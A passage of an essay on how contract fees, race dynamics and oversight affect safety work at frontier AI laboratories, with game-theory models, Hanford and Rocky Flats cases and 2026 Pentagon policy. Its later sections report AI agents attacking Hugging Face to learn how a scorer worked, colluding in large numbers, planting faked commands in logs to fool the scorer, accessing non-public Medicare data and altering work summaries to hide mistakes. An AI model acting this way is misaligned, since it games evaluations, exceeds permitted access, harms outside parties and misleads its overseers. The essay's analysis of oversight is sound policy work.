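| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In this model, a larger lead restores safety, and a given lead restores more of it when enmity is lower. Each team is a single decision-maker with a single set of stakes, so the model contains no contract and neither effect depends on how anyone pays the engineers. In a race between states, a team would consist of a sponsor and its contractors, and much of the enmity would come from politicians.

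Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to 1, where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Knowing each other's capability can also raise the risk. If two teams at the same settings know exactly how capable each of them is, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops its precautions.

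Later modeling suggests that better intelligence about a rival could either calm a sponsor or alarm it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races between states with different amounts of information about capabilities. They find that revealing what rivals can do has two opposing effects on risk, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

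### When the state behind takes the gamble

Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests that a sponsor should want as large a lead as possible, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lead can sometimes make both states less safe. It models rival states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk while still behind, and the danger to both falls if it catches up.

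A small example, separate from their model, shows why. Suppose a disaster does a state harm of 1 and losing the race does it harm of e. If the laggard waits, it is sure to lose, so its expected harm is e. If it rushes, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway, so its expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6e. Rushing is better when e is above 0.25. A state much further behind might have only a 5 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster. It would rush only if e were above about 0.67.

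A sponsor's lead can therefore be too small for the sponsor to feel secure and still large enough to make its rival desperate. Pulling further ahead might persuade the rival to give up, but the sponsor could first pass through the most dangerous part of the race. Paying the sponsor's contractor a flat fee does not change the rival's calculation.

People in an experiment behaved somewhat like these laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development advanced a player one step, while unsafe development advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

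Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that attitudes to risk would explain who took chances. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. This multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 in the baseline case of the fullest regression. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

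In the experiment, volunteers played for modest rewards, and each player's risk fell only on that player. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a cabinet would weigh a disaster that could harm its own citizens. But if the finding about opponents also applies to governments, a sponsor that hears a rival is skipping tests will want to skip some too.

### Whether a shared danger slows the race

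A disaster that would hurt everyone gives both sides a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. In one class of equilibria, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, pacing is the only stable outcome when it is high, and either can happen in between. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy.

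*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. In its model, the fear of coming second dominates both sides' decisions even if the shared downside is catastrophic, and parties that see geopolitical defeat as infinitely bad dismantle their own safeguards. The two models differ mainly in how bad losing is assumed to be. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that losing could never be worse than a disaster. If a sponsor believes that a rival's victory would end its state, no plausible level of danger will make it wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who believe this could accept at least a 10 per cent risk of losing control.

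Some analysts doubt that states are in such a race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a countable weapon, and that military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks an arms race. He may be right about spending, but a sponsor whose leaders believe they are in a race will still press its contractors accordingly.

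The models also differ on how much a contractor's own safety work can achieve if the pace stays the same. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three competing laboratories during a period when AI is automating AI research. At full speed they finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Raising every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power reduces that chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the computing power each may put into capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to 4.1 per cent.

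On those figures, extra safety work without a slower pace achieves about 30 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would. Gan assumes the 75 per cent starting point for the scenario rather than estimating it, and models companies competing for a commercial prize. But the result bears directly on a low-powered contract, which makes safety work cheaper for the contractor and leaves the sponsor free to set the pace. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all laboratories, because its rivals slow down only partly. The same could be true of one state's restraint.

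### Hanford

The American nuclear weapons programme is the nearest historical test, because the government was racing a rival state and reimbursed its contractors' costs. Applying it to AI is an inference, because a plutonium factory, unlike frontier AI, has a known product and visible hazards.

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the wartime reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for the atomic bomb. The Army paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer after the First World War, and the company wanted no profit from this job. It also agreed to give up patent rights, so it had few outside rewards.

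Physicists in Chicago planned a reactor with about 1,500 fuel channels. DuPont's engineers made room for roughly 500 more, which some of the physicists considered an expensive waste of time. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, its power soon faded because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons a reactor needs. Loading fuel into the spare channels overcame the effect. Without them, the Army would have faced a long redesign in the middle of the war.

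An auditor in 1943 could reasonably have called those channels an unnecessary expense. A fixed price or a bonus for an early start would have given a contractor a reason to leave them out. But the dollar fee doesn't fully explain why DuPont included them. Its engineers were used to building chemical plants with a margin for unexpected problems, and might have done the same under another contract.

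The spare channels also protected the supply of plutonium, which the sponsor badly wanted, but Hanford took less care with its waste. The plant put its most radioactive liquids into single-walled underground tanks, many of which leaked in later decades, and discharged weaker waste into the ground. To get plutonium sooner, it processed fuel before much of the radioactive iodine had decayed, and the iodine drifted over nearby farms and towns. DuPont earned no extra fee from this haste, but its flat fee did not prevent it because the Army set the schedule.

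### Rocky Flats

Rockwell International had a different fee arrangement at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. It ran the plant for the Department of Energy, which repaid its costs and added award fees. Rockwell therefore had little incentive to keep costs down, but officials' judgement of its performance mattered a good deal.

Rockwell received about $26.8m in award fees in fiscal years 1986 to 1988, or 84 per cent of what was available, according to GAO's *DOE's award fees at Rocky Flats*, although the plant had serious environmental, safety and health problems throughout. The pool must have been about $32m, so shortcomings of every kind cost the company only about $5m. GAO found that officials had played down the safety problems and emphasised production more, and that the Energy Department's headquarters had not reviewed the ratings.

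The department wanted warheads and graded Rockwell's performance accordingly. A flat fee would have removed this particular reward for putting production first, but the department would still have wanted the warheads.

GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) reports that, after the audit, the department required headquarters to approve each award and introduced a clause that let officials withhold fees for poor safety performance. The department also required safety, health and environmental matters to count for at least 51 per cent of the evaluation.

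A new contractor, EG&G, had taken over by the time GAO looked again in 1992. An evaluation board rated EG&G's overall performance from April to July 1991 as satisfactory, which earned no fee. The official with the final say raised the rating to "good" and awarded slightly more than $1.7m. He listed six accomplishments, some of which did not match the board's findings, and did not address many of the safety deficiencies the board had reported. He defended his decision by saying that nobody could expect EG&G to meet the board's standards at a plant with so many inherited problems.

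That defence has some force, since the department had hired EG&G to clean up after its predecessor. Still, the board had given safety matters 57 per cent of the weight, and the final decision did not show how much they counted. The race with the Soviet Union was nearly over by then, so rivalry can't explain the whole episode. The department may have wanted to keep a contractor it needed. A sponsor in a hurry to build AI would have that motive as well as fear of its rival.

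### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Sponsors today write openly about racing. In a memorandum of 9 January setting out the Department of War's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

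The memorandum turns this attitude into several of the levers that a sponsor can use without touching the fee:

- Seven lead projects must report progress every month and show a first result to users within six months. Officials will rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.
- The department must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
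- Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth included testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

A laboratory could hold a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract under this strategy and still face strong pressure. If the laboratory needed 60 days to adapt each model safely for classified networks, it would fail the procurement criterion, whatever its fee. A system could also lose its funding if its safeguards led people to use it less.

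However, the 30 days start when a model is publicly released, so a laboratory could spend six more months testing before release without breaking the rule. The memorandum is mostly about how quickly the armed forces adopt models that companies have already built. It shows how one sponsor thinks about speed and caution, but not how that sponsor would run a contract to train a new frontier model.

### The disputes over permitted use

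The same memorandum gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. It also called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military work. These demands set off the dispute with Anthropic over the company's bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks.

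Tillipman dates the supply-chain designation to 27 February, slightly earlier than The Intercept does, and reports that Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The punishment was far out of proportion to the $2m the Pentagon had committed at signing, so a different fee formula would have barely changed what the company stood to lose.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later conceded that it was "rushed". After employees protested and users organised a boycott, he announced new wording by 2 March that barred intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman reads the agreement as leaving the government to interpret those laws. Public pressure had changed the text of a military contract in less than a week, which suggests that parties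 other than the sponsor can also influence a laboratory.

These disputes are about what the Pentagon may do with a finished model. Pressure on development safety would mean rushing the tests, shrinking the safety team or training the next model before anyone understood the last one. A laboratory's limits on military use don't determine how carefully it develops a model. It could test a model for a year and then allow every lawful use. Neither Tillipman's account nor The Intercept's shows the Pentagon asking a laboratory to shorten its safety testing.

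One reported request falls between the two categories. The Intercept obtained two documents in which the Pentagon appeared to ask OpenAI to minimise how often its models refused military requests. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon said that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. OpenAI added that its tools still refuse uses that cross its published limits. The drafts are therefore evidence at most that one side considered the provision.

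Even so, it shows how a dispute over use can affect development. A laboratory that promised fewer refusals would have to train the model differently or weaken the filters around it. Officials can count refusals more easily than they can judge which ones were wise. A contract that rewarded a low count would therefore create the problem in Holmström and Milgrom's theory, with the laboratory focusing on reducing the count and neglecting the quality of decisions about what to refuse.

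Civilian agencies may face the same question. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests based on a vendor's own policies. She also notes that OpenAI relies on technical controls it operates itself, and that it is unclear whether those controls or the "any lawful use" standard would prevail if they conflicted.

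### What a flat fee still changes

The objection is right that a flat fee can't restrain the sponsor, but the fee does remove one source of pressure. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much that could reduce the risk. Suppose a team's stake in winning has two parts, 0.6 from the sponsor's hostility to its rival and 0.2 from a speed bonus paid to the contractor. Adding them is an assumption, since the original model has only one decision-maker. With a lead of 0.2, the team's safety is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Replacing the bonus with a flat fee raises safety to 0.33 and cuts the chance of disaster to 67 per cent. Doubling the lead as well would cut it to 33 per cent.

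The flat fee helps in this example, but far less than a larger lead does. It would help more if the contractor's bonus were large and the sponsor only mildly hostile. Those conditions fit a commercial race better than a military one.

A flat fee could also make a laboratory more willing to report bad test results to the sponsor. A laboratory waiting for a milestone payment loses money, at least temporarily, if it reports an alarming result from a late test, while one on a flat fee does not. A hurried sponsor may still overrule the warning, but it will at least have the chance to consider it. This only works if reporting bad news doesn't endanger the contract's renewal, and a government that ranks its projects by speed each month gives its contractors a reason to keep quiet.

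A flat fee still has some value because the sponsor has to ask for haste, and its instructions leave records. With a speed bonus, a laboratory can drop a test without any official knowing. GAO could criticise the ratings at Rocky Flats because named officials had made them. Secrecy weakens this check. At Hanford, for example, people living downwind did not learn the scale of the iodine releases until the 1980s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects a race between states to increase secrecy.

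However, a sponsor that gives up bonuses might rely more on threats. The threat of losing all federal business at once is a much cruder incentive than $2m for each day saved, and a laboratory might cut more corners in response. For the flat fee to keep incentives weak, the sponsor would also have to limit the other ways it can press the laboratory, perhaps by promising a minimum contract length or by letting someone outside the programme approve a delay.

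### Several sponsors at once

In a joint international project, such as Belfield's allied partnership, several governments would instruct the same contractor. Khalil and colleagues, citing the economists Avinash Dixit and David Martimort, list multiple principals among the known reasons for weak incentives in public bodies. Incentives can weaken when sponsors want different things. Suppose one state pays the contractor $2m for each day it delivers early, and another pays $2m for each extra day of testing. An extra day of testing then earns $2m from one state and loses $2m from the other. This leaves the contractor with no financial reason to prefer speed or testing, which is close to what a flat fee is meant to achieve.

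This depends on the second state being able to verify the testing and wanting something different from the first. Allies who feared the same rival might both pay for speed, and the contractor would then earn $4m for each day saved. Allies might also overload the contractor without meaning to. One government could want cyber defence by March, another help with intelligence analysis by April, and a third a version in its own language. Each request might be reasonable alone, but the contractor would have to staff them all and could easily take people from testing to do so.

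A joint project does have an advantage unrelated to the fee, because it reduces the number of teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' version without information, with μ and e at 1, merging two of three competing teams lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 per cent. They recommend joint projects partly for this reason and partly because working together may reduce enmity between the partners. But a joint project could increase enmity with a state left outside, which would see its competitors pool their chips and researchers.

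Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that either consolidation or the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some conditions. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. The public developer has to be cautious, though. A government that entered because it feared losing might bring more money and more haste, and paying its contractor a flat fee would not make the government more patient.

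## What a flat fee buys when safety effort cannot be observed at all

Even a patient sponsor has to find out whether the laboratory is doing the safety work, and what a flat fee achieves depends on how much the sponsor can observe and prove. Suppose a laboratory agrees to spend two weeks trying to provoke a new model into dangerous behaviour. The sponsor might have test logs that would convince a court. Its officials might have watched the staff do the work but have no record that proves it. Or the sponsor might have only the laboratory's word.

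### Effort the sponsor can prove

If the logs show conclusively whether the laboratory ran the tests, the contract can require them and the sponsor can withhold payment when the laboratory skips them. Holmström and Milgrom note that a sponsor can secure any amount of an activity that it can measure without error, at no extra cost, as long as each further unit of effort is harder than the last.

A flat fee adds little if the sponsor can enforce the safety tests. In the earlier cost example, a fixed price was worth a net $50m in tighter management, and the sponsor would no longer have to weigh that gain against the tests the laboratory might drop. Cost reimbursement would still make it easier to add tests that nobody had foreseen, but that advantage comes from incomplete plans, not from hidden effort.

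### Effort the sponsor can see but not prove

Officials who visit a laboratory may learn that the test team is inexperienced, or that a manager has told it not to look too hard. They could rarely prove this in court, but they can use it in decisions that need no proof, such as whether to hire the laboratory again.

Suppose the laboratory hopes for another year's contract with a $70m fee, which it values today at $63m. If it cuts $50m of tests, officials have an even chance of noticing, and would then refuse to renew. The cut costs the laboratory $31.5m in expected future profit. Under a firm fixed price, the laboratory keeps the full $50m saving, so it makes the cut. At a sharing ratio of 0.5, it keeps only $25m of the saving, so it runs the tests. The threat of non-renewal prevents the cut at any ratio below 0.63.

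The size of the fee affects effort here, although it did not in the basic multitask model. If next year's fee were $120m, the expected loss from dropping the tests would be $54m, and the laboratory would keep them even under a fixed price. A sponsor could therefore encourage care by offering a generous profit instead of a low-powered contract.

Both approaches rely on the sponsor carrying out its threat, which a government with only two or three suitable laboratories might not do. If officials who noticed the cut would refuse renewal only one time in five, the expected loss falls to $6.3m, and the laboratory gains from the cut at any ratio above about 0.13. A flat fee is therefore most useful to a sponsor that can see poor work but is reluctant to punish it.

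### Effort the sponsor cannot see

If officials cannot observe safety effort, they have no grounds for refusing renewal. A flat fee still removes the contract's own reward for neglecting safety, but it adds no reward for care, so the outcome depends on what the laboratory wants.

In Holmström and Milgrom's ideal case, the contractor's private burden falls by exactly as much as the sponsor's benefit rises. The two then share an objective, so a flat fee with no bonus produces the best possible result even if nobody can measure anything. Their main argument requires only that the contractor not mind how it divides its attention, but a frontier laboratory probably does mind.

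Suppose, in the earlier example with ten units of attention, that the contractor privately gains 2 from each unit of capability work, through sales, prestige or scientific interest. Suppose its staff also dislike lopsided work, at a cost of ½k(t1 − t2)², where k measures how strongly they dislike it. On a flat fee, the contractor maximises

2t1 − ½(t1 + t2 − 10)² − ½k(t1 − t2)²

If the contractor works on both capability and safety, the gain of 2 from another unit of capability must equal the added strain of the work plus the added discomfort of a wider gap between the two tasks. The strain of another unit of safety must equal the discomfort it relieves. Marginal strain and marginal discomfort are therefore both 1, so total attention is 11 units and the gap is 1/k.

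| Dislike of lopsided work (k) | Capability effort | Safety effort | Value to sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 0.5, the sponsor does slightly better than with an indifferent contractor, whose work was worth 5, because the laboratory's private interest in capability leads it to do an extra unit of work. That interest is harmless, even useful, when the staff insist on balance. Once k falls below about 0.09, the laboratory makes no safety effort, even though the contract pays no bonus.

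A private gain of 2 affects the contractor's choice exactly as a bonus of 2 would, but a flat fee removes only the bonus. If the sponsor adds a bonus of 2 on top of the private gain, safety effort falls from 4.5 to 4 at k = 0.5 and from 0.5 to zero at k = 0.1. At k = 0.05, it is zero with or without the bonus. The flat fee therefore preserves at most half a unit of safety effort in these cases, while raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 adds four units.

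Professional norms, more than the fee, then determine how much safety work gets done. A high k might describe test engineers who refuse to approve a model they have barely examined, managers who would be ashamed to release one, or safety specialists who cannot do much else. The staff's idea of a proper balance matters too. If the staff thought 8 units of capability work to 2 of safety work was right, the sponsor would get only 2 units of safety work from them, even if they gained nothing privately from capability.

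### Contractors who care about the result

Besley and Ghatak (2004), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model workers who care about their organisation's mission as well as their pay, such as doctors committed to saving lives. The worker's effort, e, is the probability that a project succeeds, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the sponsor. It gives the worker a personal satisfaction of θ, plus any bonus, b. The worker chooses

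e = b + θ

so satisfaction and bonus are perfect substitutes. If the worker has only poor offers elsewhere, the sponsor's best bonus is half the difference between π and θ, or nothing if the worker values success more than the sponsor does. The table takes π as 0.4. Its last column adds a case outside their model, in which the sponsor cannot verify success and so cannot pay for it.

| Worker's satisfaction (θ) | Best bonus | Effort with that bonus | Effort if nobody can verify success |
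|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is the best case for a flat fee, because the worker who cares most works hardest and needs no bonus. But in the original model, the sponsor can see whether the project succeeded, even though it can't see effort. Success in AI safety may mean that a rare disaster didn't happen, and it might not have happened even without the safety work. The last column is more realistic in that case, and there a sponsor with an unmotivated contractor gets nothing.

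Good offers elsewhere also weaken the case for a flat fee. If the worker with θ = 0.5 could get 0.18 above minimum pay from another employer, the sponsor would have to add a bonus of 0.1 to keep them. Researchers whom several laboratories want to hire are probably in this position.

Workers in the model get more satisfaction when the sponsor's mission matches their own. A sponsor might therefore achieve more by choosing a laboratory whose staff share its concern for safety than by adjusting the fee. Besley and Ghatak warn that such matching makes organisations conservative and hard to change, and that staff in public bodies can easily lose motivation when politicians impose policies on them. A government that recruited cautious researchers and then ordered them to hurry could destroy the motivation it was relying on.

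The model also complicates any future test of flat fees. In it, mission-driven organisations with smaller bonuses show more effort than those with larger ones when outside pay is similar, because motivated people need less inducement. If researchers found that laboratories on flat fees were more careful, the reason might be that cautious laboratories had accepted flat fees more readily.

Motivation can also change. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, study a workforce whose motivation evolves through socialisation. Firms employ people in pairs, some motivated and some selfish, and a pair produces nothing unless both members make an effort. This reasonably describes much safety work, where one careless person can spoil a test. If 90 per cent of staff take care without extra pay, a randomly chosen pair is fully careful 81 per cent of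 the time and a team of six only 53 per cent. A laboratory can also lose its most motivated people. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* mentions an Anthropic employee who quit to warn about the technology's risks.

### Whether cost records help

A sponsor that reimburses costs can ask to see the accounts, which a fixed-price sponsor often cannot. If a laboratory has billed no staff time or computing for testing, the sponsor has good reason to think it did none. The accounts are weaker evidence that the laboratory did the work well, or even that the work it billed as testing was testing.

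A flat fee with full reimbursement gives a laboratory no financial reason to mislabel costs, because the sponsor repays every dollar at the same rate under any heading. Suppose the sponsor instead tries to encourage safety by repaying all safety costs but only half of capability costs. A laboratory that reports $80m of capability spending as safety spending then collects an extra $40m, more than half of a $70m fee. A quota also encourages mislabelling. If the contract requires the laboratory to spend a fifth of a $1,000m budget on safety, the laboratory can spend $120m, relabel another $80m and report that it has complied.

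Holmström and Milgrom model the manipulation of accounting figures as another activity the contractor can choose. If manipulation wastes resources, the sponsor should weigh that waste against the real work its incentives encourage. Paying equally for safety spending and other spending avoids the problem, but it no longer favours safety.

Many costs also have no correct label as either safety or commercial spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, as do tools that show engineers why a model failed. An honest laboratory and a dishonest one could both charge this work to safety, and an auditor would struggle to tell them apart.

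Hours worked also don't measure results. Ten testers who spend a month repeating last year's attacks cost as much as ten who spend it looking for new ones.

### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, outsiders had an unusually good chance to see inside a frontier laboratory. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the automated scorer worked.

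METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two people from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously thought only one or two agents attacked the company.

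Repeated visits improved the investigation of the intrusion, for which OpenAI and METR had planned only two days on site. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a broader set of nearly 1,200, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the main message board, and substantially revised their account. A government inspector who left after the first visit would have understood the intrusion much less well.

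Even so, the investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

The scope of the investigation matters more to a sponsor. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated itself. Even readers who learn a great deal about the agents' misconduct can therefore learn very little about how much safety work OpenAI had done beforehand.

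The records were not fully reliable, because agents had planted faked commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, wrongly expecting the scorer to read their logs. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful tampering. A sponsor that paid according to such logs would be relying on records that the contractor's AI could alter.

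The investigation also illustrates why cost is a poor measure of safety work. The team used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and its AI assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. The investigators did not notice for some time, and an invoice would not have revealed the omission.

METR acknowledges that inspectors can have mixed motives too. It took no payment, but it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving several developers' agents and wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data.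 Investigators could then learn more about causes, but they would still have to judge how much care was enough.

### The delay over Medicare

A second case shows how long a serious fault can stay hidden. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* date this to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later. The company told the agency responsible 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public.

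The agency read the email the next day and took four more days to confirm the weakness. Australian officials did not clearly understand the agent's actions until a technical briefing almost two weeks after the email, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. An inquiry will examine why the country's security agencies did not detect the access themselves.

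Australia was not OpenAI's sponsor in this work, so the case provides no evidence about the effect of a fee, but it does show what a sponsor might miss. If Australia had paid OpenAI a bonus for each month without a reported breach of Australia's own systems, OpenAI would have collected it for June, July and August.

OpenAI seems not to have known about the access until August. The company discovered it during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A contract cannot make managers report what they have not noticed, although it could pay for more people to look. But from August, the Australian government did not know what OpenAI had found. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the response was "not good enough" and that the company would support mandatory reporting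 of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Companies also decide which incidents are worth reporting. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report recounted in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late.

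On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for reporting unexpected model behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no fixed timetable for complex ones. Its own staff decide which cases to publish. OpenAI also cautioned that its first six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, so a sponsor could not use them to compare laboratories' safety.

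Testing may become less informative as models improve. Developers have said that some models can tell when they are being tested, and that a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts as it does. Two of OpenAI's six reports describe models altering summaries of their work, in one case to cover up mistakes. Kai Chen, the company's head of alignment research, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed". If a careful laboratory can't fully trust its own tests, a sponsor will find it even harder to tell careful work from careless work by the results.

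### What a sponsor could still write into a contract

Critics of the flat fee could accept all this and still argue that officials don't need to see safety effort directly if they can check what went into the work, how the model performs and what later goes wrong. If those measures were good enough, the sponsor could return to stronger incentives and avoid some slack.

Inputs are the easiest to check. A contract could require 60 days between the end of training and release, a set number of chip-hours for testing, and a set team size. These terms would make it hard for a laboratory to skip testing, and the waiting period would protect testing time, which a speed bonus threatens most. But the laboratory could still comply by leaving the model idle for 60 days, or by giving the chips to people who do not know what to look for.

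The sponsor could also check results by testing the finished model on questions the laboratory has never seen and so cannot prepare for. But these tests could miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves in one run out of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If customers then ran it a million times a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. The sponsor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Testing agents one at a time could also miss behaviour that appears only when they interact, as in the Hugging Face attack.

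Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, and lawmakers are considering ways to make more of them visible. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues observe that much of the best information about AI research stays inside companies, and that the law does not require companies to disclose most of it. They describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require US developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically send the government confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

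If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare case, starting when OpenAI's security team recorded the access, Australia would have heard by about 15 August. That is nearly four weeks earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the event. It is also doubtful that the case would have counted as critical, since Australian ministers called its impact relatively minor.

Fines for incidents can discourage laboratories from reporting them. Suppose a laboratory pays $50m for each incident it reports, and outsiders discover a concealed one only 20 per cent of the time. If the fine for a discovered incident is also $50m, concealment costs the laboratory $10m on average. To make reporting cheaper, the sponsor would have to charge more than $250m for each concealed incident that comes to light. A flat fee with no fines removes this reason to conceal incidents, but the laboratory then loses nothing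 under the contract when its model does harm.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts have a similar weakness because they ask laboratories to forecast their own risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls self-reporting a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment instead.

Together these measures could let a sponsor prove whether a good deal of safety work was done, and the critics are right that a flat fee is a poor substitute for requiring that work. But a bonus for each completed test on a list would draw staff away from open-ended searches for dangers that are not on it. A minimum requirement with no reward for exceeding it would divert them less.

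Holmström and Milgrom suggest restricting the activities that compete for a contractor's attention when its performance is hard to judge. In the example with k = 0.1, a rule that halved the laboratory's private gain from capability, from 2 to 1 per unit, would raise safety effort from 0.5 to 2.75 units, even though the sponsor still could not observe it.

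## Whether commercial revenue outweighs anything in the contract

A sponsor can set its own bonus to zero, but it cannot remove the rewards a laboratory earns in the market. As the attention example showed, an outside reward for capability work draws effort away from safety just as a bonus does. On this view, the form of the fee hardly matters while a laboratory also sells to the public. How far this holds depends on how large the outside rewards are and how strongly they favour capability over safety.

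### Revenue against contract size

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements capped each company at $200m. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $184m a day, so the cap equals about 26 hours of sales. The $2m the Pentagon committed at signing equals about 16 minutes of sales.

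Anthropic's revenue figures are well sourced because they come from the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November, before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months to 30 September, compared with $4.59 billion for all of 2025.

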